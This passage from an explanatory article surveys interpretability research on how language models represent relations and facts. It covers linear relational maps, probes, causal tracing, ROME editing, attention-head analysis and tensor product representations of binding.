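Hernandez and colleagues test causality by running the map backwards, using the edit described earlier, $\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$, where $o'$ comes from another subject that has the desired answer. In the example, to give Austria the answer for France, we need $o' - o$ = (−1, 2) − (1, 3) = (−2, −1). Undoing $W$ multiplies the first coordinate by 2.5, so $\Delta s = (-5, -1)$ and the edited Austria is at (−4, 0). The network's function sends this to (−1.43, 2). The edit goes well past France, but the curve is so flat there that the output is still closest to Paris. Hernandez and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of the edit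 because larger edits worked better.

In practice, $W$ has many directions that hardly affect the output, and inverting it would amplify the noise in them. The researchers therefore invert only the strongest directions, between 17 and 243 of them depending on the relation. An edit succeeds if the new object becomes the model's top prediction. The test doesn't check whether the model's predictions of other facts about the subject stay the same.

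Causality is in one way an easier test than faithfulness, because it starts from the object state for the desired answer and needs only a direction that leads there. For faithfulness, the map has to produce the answer itself.

### What happened in GPT-J

The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. It includes factual relations, commonsense ones such as the colour of a fruit, linguistic ones such as the past tense of a verb, and social biases such as the gender associated with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues kept the roughly half of the facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and repeated each measurement with 24 random draws of examples. In 48% of the relations, the map's output matched GPT-J's for more than 60% of subjects.

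In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the faithfulness test on 28 of the relations with a newer open model, OLMo-3-7B. They chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation using the same subjects they scored, which may inflate the results slightly.

| Relation | Distinct objects | Map agrees with GPT-J | Edit works in GPT-J | Map agrees with OLMo-3-7B |
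|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb's past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% | not tested |
| Country's largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% | 92% |
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| Person's university | 69 | 64% | 91% | 59% |
| Landmark's continent | 5 | 56% | 91% | 92% |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 36% | 68% | 80% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% | 54% |
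| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% | 7% |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% | 5% |

Hernandez and colleagues compared the map with four simpler methods, all of which were less faithful. Decoding $s$ directly did badly, and so did translation, which adds the average difference between $o$ and $s$. The third method calculated the Jacobian map from the subject's input embedding. Its poor results suggest that the early layers add information about the subject that the name's tokens don't carry by themselves.

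The fourth was a linear regression on the same eight examples. It has the same form as the Jacobian map, but eight pairs of vectors provide very little information about a matrix with 16.8 million entries. The Jacobians provide much more because they describe how the model responds to changes in every direction. The Jacobian map's success on new subjects is good evidence that the model processes those subjects similarly.

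The clearest failure was company CEOs. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of dozens of companies, but no method matched its answers more than 6% of the time at any layer. In most of the relations with the worst results, the objects are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that sets of such names are too large for the model to encode linearly at one layer. The model might still use one function for all companies. That function could even be linear but not captured by the Jacobians, since Ravfogel and colleagues fitted maps on many more examples and recovered the answers' unembedding vectors, which they say the Jacobian method had failed to do.

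Edits worked 81% of the time on average, compared with 59% for forward predictions. The edits did about as well as replacing the subject's whole hidden state with the other subject's, and their effects differed from those of writing the answer's vector into the subject's position. These results are evidence that GPT-J uses the information along these directions. Hernandez and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.84 between the two scores across relations, but they chose $\beta$ to make the scores agree as closely as possible. With $\beta = 1$, the correlation is 0.58.

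Whether the map works also depends on the layer. For the sport an athlete plays, it works from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, then fails abruptly. The late failure disappears when the prompt lists only names and sports, with no words between them. The likely reason is again that the hidden state at a name is used to predict the next word, which in the shortened prompt is the sport.

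### Reading an answer that the model doesn't give

The same map can decode a relation's object from a prompt that doesn't mention the relation. Hernandez and colleagues use the term "attribute lens" for applying a relation's map to any hidden state and decoding the result into tokens. For the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports gives basketball and the lens for universities gives Princeton, both correct for the former US senator.

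They also used the lens on prompts meant to draw a false answer from GPT-J. One kind states a falsehood twice, such as that the capital city of England is Oslo, and then leaves a third statement for the model to complete. The other states the falsehood once and tells the model to repeat it exactly. Each kind had 11,891 prompts, all about facts that GPT-J gets right without the distraction.

| Prompt | GPT-J's top token is true | Lens's top token is true | True answer in lens's top three |
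|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | 2% | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | 3% | 63% | 78% |

So the subject's hidden state can contain the right answer while the model outputs a wrong one. The right answer can also still rank high in the output, since it was among GPT-J's own top three tokens for 41% of the repetition prompts. We therefore can't use the lens to predict which stored facts will determine what a model writes.

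### Other layers and other questions

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested linearity without Jacobians or labelled objects. They took the hidden state of a sentence on its own and trained a probe to predict what the model would answer if a prompt also asked a question about the sentence. For each permitted answer $y$, the probe computes

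$$p(y \mid s) = \frac{\exp(w_y^\top s + b_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'}^\top s + b_{y'})}$$

Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the probe's probabilities and the model's. This objective is stricter than faithfulness, which requires only that their top answers match.

The questions were about a sentence's language, its tense, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. The table shows how well the probe's top answer agreed with the model's at a middle layer, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false labels.

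| Question | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Tense | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Truth | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Fact or opinion | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Llama and Gemma had equal scores for tense, but the divergence was 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. A linear probe therefore reproduced Gemma's choice of tense much better than its confidence.

A probe can also succeed trivially if the model always gives the same answer. To detect this, Valer and colleagues compare the entropy (spread) of the model's average probabilities with the average entropy of its individual answers:

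$$\text{collapse} = 1 - H(\bar p) + \overline{H(p)}$$

This is close to 1 if every sentence gets nearly the same probabilities. Gemma scored 0.91 on fact or opinion, so its result there means little.

Language and tense were linearly decodable from early layers. In Llama, scores for truth and opinion peaked in the middle layers. Rewording the question usually made little difference at the middle layers. Llama's score for truth stayed at 0.93 when the question used "valid" and "invalid", or "yes" and "no". Asking in Italian for the language lowered Llama's score from 0.98 to 0.90.

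Valer and colleagues found that the Jacobian map came close to their probe only on truth, and they conclude that it misses linear structure. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two methods needed different prompts. Also, in four of the eight combinations of model and question, the search for $\beta$ ended at 5, the largest value allowed, so a larger value might have worked better.

These questions also differ from asking for a country's capital, because they have between 2 and 20 possible answers and the probe trains on thousands of sentences. The probe could learn to sort sentences into so few classes even if the network doesn't handle any relation between entities in a uniform way.

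### Sorting subjects into a few classes

The same concern applies to the original 47 relations. Of the 22 with more than 60% faithfulness in GPT-J, 12 have ten or fewer distinct objects. For example, if the hidden states for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum share a direction that means roughly "European", a map from landmarks to continents that picks out this direction will give the right continent for both. The same direction would give the right continent for European rivers, footballers and cheeses. Success would then show that the model groups European things together, but not that it represents where a particular landmark is.

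Comparing the map with a constant answer removes part of this worry. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted maps by regression in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On held-out facts, the maps agreed with the models 53% to 56% of the time, averaged over 28 relations, compared with about 20% for always giving the relation's most common token. But a constant answer is a weak baseline. If a relation's answers were five equally common continents, a constant answer would score 20%, while a map that only sorted subjects by continent would score 100%.

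Scoring only the first token of the object shrinks the set of answers further. The names of the 69 universities in the dataset start with only 37 different tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that returned "University" for everyone would therefore agree with the model 59% of the time, the same score as the real map.

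Their first results for presidents' birth and election years were even more misleading. The map scored 100% on both because OLMo writes a separate space token before a number, so the map only had to predict the space. With the space in the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

A small number of possible answers can't explain all the results, though. One map gets the past tense right for 95% of verbs, with 76 possible objects, and each of the 24 capitals begins with a different GPT-J token.

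Lu and colleagues link linearity to an error that sorting would produce. They made up 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked the models about them. The right response is to decline, but one model placed the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States. The models invented answers more often for the more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Their wrong answers about real subjects were also more often of the right kind for linear relations, such as a wrong country instead of something that isn't a country.

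We would expect this if the model had a general operation that maps anything resembling a landmark to some country. It is evidence of shared processing, but this processing works equally well when no fact supports the answer. The correlations don't establish that the linear operation causes the errors, since relations with a few common answers are also easier to guess.

### One map per relation, or one per property?

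If the maps mainly extract broad properties, maps for different relations should have a lot in common. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested this by compressing them. In GPT-J, 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced these with tensor networks, which build every matrix from shared parts. In the simplest version,

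$$W_r = B\Big(\sum_k c_k(r)\, T_k\Big)A$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the subject's 4,096 coordinates to a few, a weighted mixture of small matrices $T_k$ transforms them, and $B$ expands the result again. The relations share the matrices $T_k$, but the weights $c_k(r)$ depend on the relation's embedding. With 50 reduced coordinates and eight small matrices, the whole system has about 460,000 parameters.

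Networks with under a million parameters predicted the correct object more often than the 47 Jacobian maps, which averaged 41%. That comparison favours the networks because, unlike the maps, they were trained on the correct answers. On held-out facts from a larger set of 79 relations, the networks averaged 42%, against 30% for always guessing the most common object. They also beat separately trained low-rank matrices, a more informative comparison because the matrices had the same kind of training but shared nothing between relations.

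Christ and colleagues then applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The three maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a personality trait were interchangeable, each scoring about 65% on the others' subjects. Some overlaps had little to do with meaning. The map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, presumably because "strongest" starts like "strong". Another group of maps mostly copied part of the subject, such as the person's name from the name of a theorem.

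They conclude that the maps extract properties, such as a gender or a country, and don't encode particular relations. The gender example doesn't quite support this, because "is associated with the gender" is arguably one relation with three kinds of subject, which a model with relational structure should treat alike. In the original dataset, most maps also did best on their own relation.

Arithmetic gave a different result. Christ and colleagues made 50 relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", trained a network on some of them and had it generate maps for the others. The generated maps were right 96% of the time. The same subject, 13, has to lead to 19 under one relation and 10 under another, so a broad property of 13 wouldn't be enough to produce the right answers. With ordinary relations, the network succeeded only when a new relation was so close to a training relation that their maps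 were nearly interchangeable. Linear maps can evidently distinguish similar relations, at least when the relations have a regular order, as numbers do.

### Is the relation in the matrix or in the offset?

The map's two parts, $Ws$ and the offset, may not contribute equally. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) removed the offset, which leaves Paccanaro and Hinton's original form. They used GPT-J and relations from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of word pairs.

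| Relations | $Ws$ alone | Matrix with offset |
|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between word forms, such as plurals | 90% | 95% |
| Other relations, such as animals and their young | 40% | 61% |

Adding an offset to the subject couldn't reproduce the word forms, so the map relies mostly on the matrix for those. Llama-7b, which has a different arrangement of blocks, gave similar results. In German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% on plurals and the full map 68%. For the colours of things, they scored 19% and 70%.

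Scoring only the first token also makes these results harder to interpret, because copying the subject counts as a success wherever the longer word begins with the stem's own token. For adjectives and their "-ness" forms, the matrix's top prediction was the complete word in 7 cases, only the stem in 35 and something else in 6. For plurals, the top prediction was the full plural in all 42 cases that Xia and Kalita counted, so this problem doesn't arise. They didn't test whether edits based on these maps change the model's output.

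For facts about countries, the offset seems to contain most of the information specific to the relation. Rohweder and colleagues chose 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, such as Turkey, and for which OLMo-3-7B knows both. The ordinary map for capitals found 12 of the 22. Combining its offset with the matrix from the map for largest cities also found 12 capitals. In the opposite swap, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8. The capital offset alone found no capitals, and with a matrix from a prompt about currencies it found 6.

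The arithmetic of the last step explains how this can work. Leaving aside normalisation, the score for token $x$ is

$$w_x^\top(\beta W s + b) = \beta\, w_x^\top W s + w_x^\top b$$

The first term depends on the subject and can raise the scores of all words associated with Turkey, including Ankara and Istanbul. The second is the same for every subject and can raise the scores of capitals in general, so Ankara gets both increases. Models learn to add up associations between words in this way early in next-token training, and doing so doesn't require a matrix that specifically maps countries to capitals.

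It also makes the successful edits weaker evidence. If the matrix for capitals mostly describes how a country's hidden state affects the output in general, an edit calculated from it may change the model's representation of the whole country rather than just its capital. Hernandez and colleagues' test would count either result as a success.

Rohweder and colleagues found further support for this view with a test that leaves out the relation. For each type of entity, they averaged Jacobians from the neutral prompt "X is known for" and applied the result to the difference between a subject's hidden state and those of other entities of its type. They checked how highly the output ranked the answer the model gives when asked about a relation. Across the 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own map. In six other models, the correlation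 was between 0.43 and 0.69. Apparently, a relation is easy to decode linearly mainly when the model already associates the object with the subject, even without a prompt that names the relation.

The map for continents is much more faithful than the ranking predicts, because there are few possible answers. The maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs are much less faithful than it predicts, and there are hundreds of possible answers for each.

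Swapping the maps for fathers and mothers would be the best test of whether a map encodes a relation, but both maps agree with OLMo-3-7B only 7% of the time, too rarely for the test to be useful. The dataset lists both parents for 748 people, and the answers to both relations are names, so the offset couldn't help merely by favouring one kind of answer, as it can with capitals and currencies.

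## Which parts of the network supply the relation?

A linear map from countries to capitals summarises everything the network does between two hidden states, so it doesn't show which components supply the relation. In the usual account of how a model completes "The capital of France is", early layers add information about France to the hidden state at "France". Attention brings information about the word "capital" to the last position, and attention heads at that position then extract "Paris" from the state at "France". This account rests mainly on interventions from 2022 and 2023, and newer experiments have complicated it.

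### Corrupting the subject and repairing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times. The clean run uses the ordinary prompt. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embedding of "France", which usually spoils the answer. The last run repeats the corrupted one but restores a single hidden state $h$ to its value from the clean run. If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of "Paris" in the three runs,

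$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the outputs of feed-forward blocks at this token instead recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring those of attention blocks recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

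The roles of attention and feed-forward blocks may differ in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more to factual recall at the subject's last token than feed-forward blocks do.

Causal tracing provides little evidence about the relation, because the noise affects only the subject. A large effect at "France" shows that the state there carries information about France that the answer depends on. That information could be the capital or just which country the prompt is about. In this prompt, "capital" also comes before "France", so attention could already have brought the relation into the state at "France".

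### How "capital" selects "Paris"

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied when information reaches the last position. They stopped that position from attending to chosen words over several consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. This order across layers was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt. The last position has therefore probably received information about "capital" before information about France arrives.

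Geva and colleagues decoded the subject's state with the unembedding matrix and took the top 50 tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, these included "NFL", "quarterback" and "throws". After leaving out common words, they measured the share of these tokens that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks at the subject's position reduced the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention blocks.

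They also decoded what each block adds to the last position. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block's top token was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward blocks. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when the last position couldn't attend to the subject. When attention extracted the answer, that token ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the heads weren't just copying the most prominent token.

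Some part of the network has to select the capital from the enriched state, whether that state is a loose collection of associated words or holds a separate answer for each relation, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' construction.

Each attention head's matrix is fixed, so once "capital" has reached the last position, it can affect what attention extracts from "France" only by changing how much each head attends to "France". Later feed-forward blocks can still change the result. If attention does most of this selection, some heads should have matrices that turn countries into capitals.

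### Reading a relation from a head's weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, look for such heads without running the model. Their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), calculates a table for each head,

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

where $E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_{VO}$ is the head's matrix and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. The number in row "France" and column "Paris" measures how much the head raises the score of "Paris" when it reads the embedding of "France". This is a bilinear score like the one Nickel and colleagues used for knowledge graphs, except that the matrix comes from the head's own weights and nobody fits it to known facts.

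To test a head for a relation $R$, Elhelo and Geva take a list $D_R$ of pairs such as (France, Paris) and calculate

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[t \in \text{top}_k(m_s)\big]$$

Here $m_s$ is the row for $s$, and the bracket counts 1 if $t$ is among the $k$ highest numbers in that row. Suppose a head has these scores, which are invented:

| | Paris | Berlin | Vienna | French | German |
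|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Germany | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Austria | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

With $k = 1$, the head gets two of the three capitals and no languages. With $k = 2$, it gets all three capitals and two of the three languages, so the same head appears to implement both relations. For most relations, Elhelo and Geva use $k = 10$, or 25 for Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. They count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

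These scores predict fairly well what heads do when the model runs. Elhelo and Geva gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked which tokens each head promoted. The heads' behavior correlated with their MAPS scores at 0.85 for capitals and 0.62 for languages.

They then removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation, up to 150, by setting their outputs to zero. The table gives the accuracy of Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The last column shows its accuracy on other relations before and after the same removal.

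| Relation | All heads | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other relations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89%, 89% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |

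The model needs these heads to name capitals, but they may not be specific to capitals. A head that promoted everything French given "France" could put both "Paris" and "French" in its top ten, and so count towards both relations. The control tasks don't rule this out, because Elhelo and Geva chose only relations for which fewer than 15% of the removed heads were also relation heads. This excludes the relations most likely to depend on the same heads as capitals. A better test would remove only the heads that score high for capitals and low for languages, and check whether the model can still name languages.

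In all six models that Elhelo and Geva studied, many heads implement each relation to varying degrees, and some heads implement several relations. Of the heads they could classify, 38% in GPT-2 XL and 11% in Llama-3.1-70B implemented relations from more than one of four broad categories, such as factual knowledge and translation. MAPS leaves out the weights that determine where a head attends, so it can't be used to explain how the word "capital" leads the model to use the right heads.

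### Classifying the relation at the end of the prompt

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) tests whether a probe can identify the relation from the outputs of individual attention heads just before the model names the object. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so a probe can also use only the part that comes from the subject.

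The sentences come from FewRel, a collection of texts labelled with Wikidata relations. The model is given a sentence with the subject and object blanked out, then writes it again with the blanks filled in, so it has processed all the words that express the relation before it reaches the object. The probe gets five examples of each of five relations and then classifies new sentences, with a chance accuracy of 20%.

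| What the probe reads | Accuracy across four models |
|---|---|
| Each head's contribution separately | 90% to 91% |
| Attention output as a whole | 75% to 87% |
| Each head's contribution from the subject's last token only | 65% |

The drop to 65% suggests that much of the information about the relation comes from words other than the subject, as Geva and colleagues' account would predict.

When the probe had to choose among all 16 relations, the average F1 score fell to between 67% and 72%, and scores varied widely by relation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to and 40% for "part of". Precision was lower for relations that have many different objects in Wikidata, and for those whose subjects and objects tend to be connected by several relations. Precision was higher when the probe relied on fewer heads. Popovič and Färber suggest that overlapping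 relations may share directions in the hidden state, but note that the correlations can't establish this.

The probe might also just detect words typical of each relation. It classified relations more easily when their example sentences used similar vocabulary, and in one sentence it counted the word "bridge" as evidence for the relation "crosses". Only 5% to 8% of its errors closely matched the pattern that reliance on typical words would produce, but this check misses cases where such words led the probe to the right relation. Popovič and Färber didn't intervene on the model, so their results show only that the relation can be decoded where the model needs it.

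### Adding the answer early or late

Another problem with replacing a hidden state is that it erases what earlier layers put there, so it is hard to distinguish a component that supplies the answer from one that passes it on. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) replace weights instead. They fine-tuned (further trained) four pretrained models on made-up facts about which actors starred together in invented films. They then ran prompts about these facts with the fine-tuned weights at some positions and the original weights at the others.

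Suppose the capital of France were a new fact of this kind, and the prompt were "The capital of France is". Using the fine-tuned weights only at "France" would test whether the model adds the capital to its representation of the country while processing the name. Using them only at "is" would test whether the model can supply the capital at the end of the prompt.

The model did nearly as well with fine-tuned weights at only the first actor's name and the last position as with fine-tuned weights everywhere. With fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two positions, it gave almost no right answers. Sometimes one of the two positions was enough. With fine-tuned weights only at the last position, the right actor was among Gemma's top five tokens about half the time. In that case, the state at the first actor's name came entirely from weights never trained on the fact, so it can't have contained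 the answer.

This differs from the account in which attention extracts an answer already present at the subject. The difference may be partly due to the choice of models. The late route was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in Pythia and GPT-2 XL, and Geva and colleagues had studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

Nief and colleagues also separated learning a fact from learning how to answer that type of question. They trained one model on statements that always named the two actors in the same order, and another on statements in both orders. Models usually don't learn the reverse of a statement from seeing it in one order, so the one-order model had learned the format but not the answers to reversed questions. In Gemma and Llama 3, transferring weights from the two-order model at the last position let the one-order model answer most of these questions correctly. The weights that mattered were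 the attention output matrices and the feed-forward blocks, mainly in the last quarter of the layers.

Feed-forward blocks at the end of the prompt therefore matter more here than in Geva and colleagues' experiments. The difference could come from the method, or from testing newly taught facts rather than facts from pretraining. In a more realistic test, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, and on rephrased versions of those articles. The name and last position were again enough together, but each was weaker alone.

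### Does it matter where a fact is stored?

If a fact has a location, changing the weights there should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block as a memory. When the model reads "France", the first half of the block produces a vector $k_*$, the key, and $W$ turns it into a value. To make the model say that France's capital is Rome, ROME finds a value $v_*$ that leads to this answer and sets

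$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

The vector $\Lambda$ ensures that $\hat W k_* = v_*$, and $C$, calculated from ordinary text, keeps the effect on other keys small.

Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose correct answer was still the old one, it preferred that answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest effects.

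These scores are weaker evidence about relations than about subjects. The key depends on the subject, not the relation, so the new value has to change France's capital without changing its language. ROME penalises changes to how the model completes "France is a", which is meant to preserve other facts about France. But the main scores only test the same relation for other subjects, so they don't show whether those other facts survive the edit.

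Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a layer's tracing effect for a fact predicts how well ROME edits that fact at that layer. Across 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for editing GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

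Part of the reason is that success varied too little to leave much to predict. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement, on average, at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. That can't explain everything, because they reached the same conclusion when they scored reworded prompts and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods. They found the closest link in an artificial task, where they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, but tracing still explained only another 3% of the variation in success.

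Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing finds where a representation carries information about a fact, which can differ from where an edit would change the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what others contribute. A successful edit at one layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the original fact there.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, reply that a fact's location affects what the model can do with it. They taught OLMo-7b facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked what language people in John Doe's city speak, which makes the new fact the first step in the reasoning. In a second set, the model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and had to name the mayor of the city that contains a particular temple, which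 makes the new fact the last step. Feng and colleagues allowed training to change only some of the 32 layers, then measured the average rank of the right answer, where 0 is best.

| Layers that training could change | New fact comes first | New fact comes last |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| Last 8 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts themselves perfectly in each of the first three cases, so testing only the taught statement would have shown no difference between early and late storage. But a model that retrieves "Tokyo" only in its last layers has too few layers left to get from Tokyo to Japanese. Feng and colleagues recommend editing facts throughout the network for this reason.

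They use "extractive structures" to mean the components that retrieve a new fact and work out its consequences, and propose that models learn these components in pretraining by seeing the implications of facts they already know. To test this, they assigned a random animal to each of 20 cities and invented two relations. If "John Doe dax Tokyo" and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained the model on both kinds of statement for 80 names, taught it "dax" facts about 20 new names, and tested it on the corresponding "wug" statements. The model did much worse when all the "wug" statements had come first in the original training, even though it had learned both kinds equally well.

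Feng and colleagues also took the change in weights from learning the "wug" statements after the "dax" ones, and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different "dax" facts. The average rank of the right animal for these different facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When the change came from a model that had learned only the "wug" statements, the rank improved to 8.38. The learned step from city to animal therefore worked for pairings of people and cities that had played no part in learning it, although the step could itself be a table of 20 entries, since the animals were random.

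## Do models represent relations they have only just read?

A model may have been trained on the capital of France thousands of times, and fine-tuning put even the invented films in Nief and colleagues' experiments into the weights. A pairing made up for a single prompt is a stronger test, because the weights can't already contain it. If a model is given the text "Lina is red and Niko is blue" and reliably gives the right colour for each person, it must get the pairing from the text. Feng and Steinhardt observe in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) that this information has to be in the hidden states.

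However, the model could copy the colour that follows "Lina" when a question arrives, without having paired the words as it read. Researchers therefore look for the pairing in the hidden states and try to change it there.

### Why a sum of words loses the pairing

Binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. Adding vectors, the simplest way to combine them, discards this information. If a model represented a sentence as the sum of one vector per word, "Lina is red and Niko is blue" and "Lina is blue and Niko is red" would have the same representation. A separate vector for every pairing would avoid this, but a thousand names and a thousand attributes would require a million vectors, and learning the vectors for Lina would not help the model learn those for Niko.

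In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor product representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe how it works. Each filler (a piece of content, such as red) has a vector $f$, and each role (the place it fills, such as the colour of Lina) has a vector $r$. The outer product $f r^\top$ multiplies every coordinate of the filler by every coordinate of the role, which gives a matrix for each pair. Adding these matrices represents the whole structure:

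$$T = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top$$

Retrieving a filler is called unbinding. It needs a vector $u_j$ whose dot product with $r_j$ is 1 and whose dot product with every other role is 0:

$$T u_j = \sum_i f_i\,(r_i^\top u_j) = f_j$$

Suppose red is (2, 1) and blue is (0, 3), and the roles for Lina and Niko are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then "Lina is red and Niko is blue" becomes

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

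The unbinding vector for Lina is (1, −1), and multiplying $T$ by it gives (2, 1), the vector for red. The unbinding vector for Niko is (0, 1), and multiplying $T$ by it gives (0, 3), the vector for blue. If Lina and Niko swapped colours, $T$ would have rows (2, 2) and (4, 1), and the same unbinding vectors would return blue for Lina and red for Niko.

Unbinding is exact only if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so role vectors with $d$ coordinates allow at most $d$ roles. The stack of answers in Ravfogel and colleagues' construction is a special case in which the roles are the relations and each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

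### One structure behind several methods

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that several ways of studying hidden states work because the states have this structure. They approximate a hidden state as

$$h \approx W\,\text{vec}(T) + b$$

where $\text{vec}(T)$ is the matrix $T$ written out as one long vector. Training adjusts the fillers, the roles, $W$ and $b$ to reproduce the hidden states of a network whose own weights stay fixed.

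They first tested the approximation on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six numbers. When it replaced the true hidden state, the networks still produced the right sequence 99.97% of the time. They then used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. In three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the approximation accounted for over 60% of the variation in the hidden state at the full stop. In models designed to represent whole sentences, it accounted for over 90%.

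Zhang and McCoy used the fitted approximation to calculate their own version of each method, which they compared with the ordinary version. One method, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary.

| Method | What it does to a tensor product | Result of the calculated version |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies between vectors | Changes one filler, which adds the same offset whatever the other fillers are | As accurate as ordinary analogies, or more so |
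| Linear probes | Unbinds one role | About as accurate as trained probes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Gives each pairing of filler and role its own direction | Accounts for 96% of the variation on average, slightly less than trained ones |
| Replacing a hidden state | Replaces the filler in one role | Effects correlate above 0.999 with those of ordinary replacement |

The last result is causal evidence. In the prompt, the linguist will see the student, and the model has to complete "the student will be seen by the". Zhang and McCoy calculated how the model's state should change if the subject were different, rather than copying a state from a second prompt about an actor. When they made this change, the model's answer shifted almost exactly as it did with a copied state.

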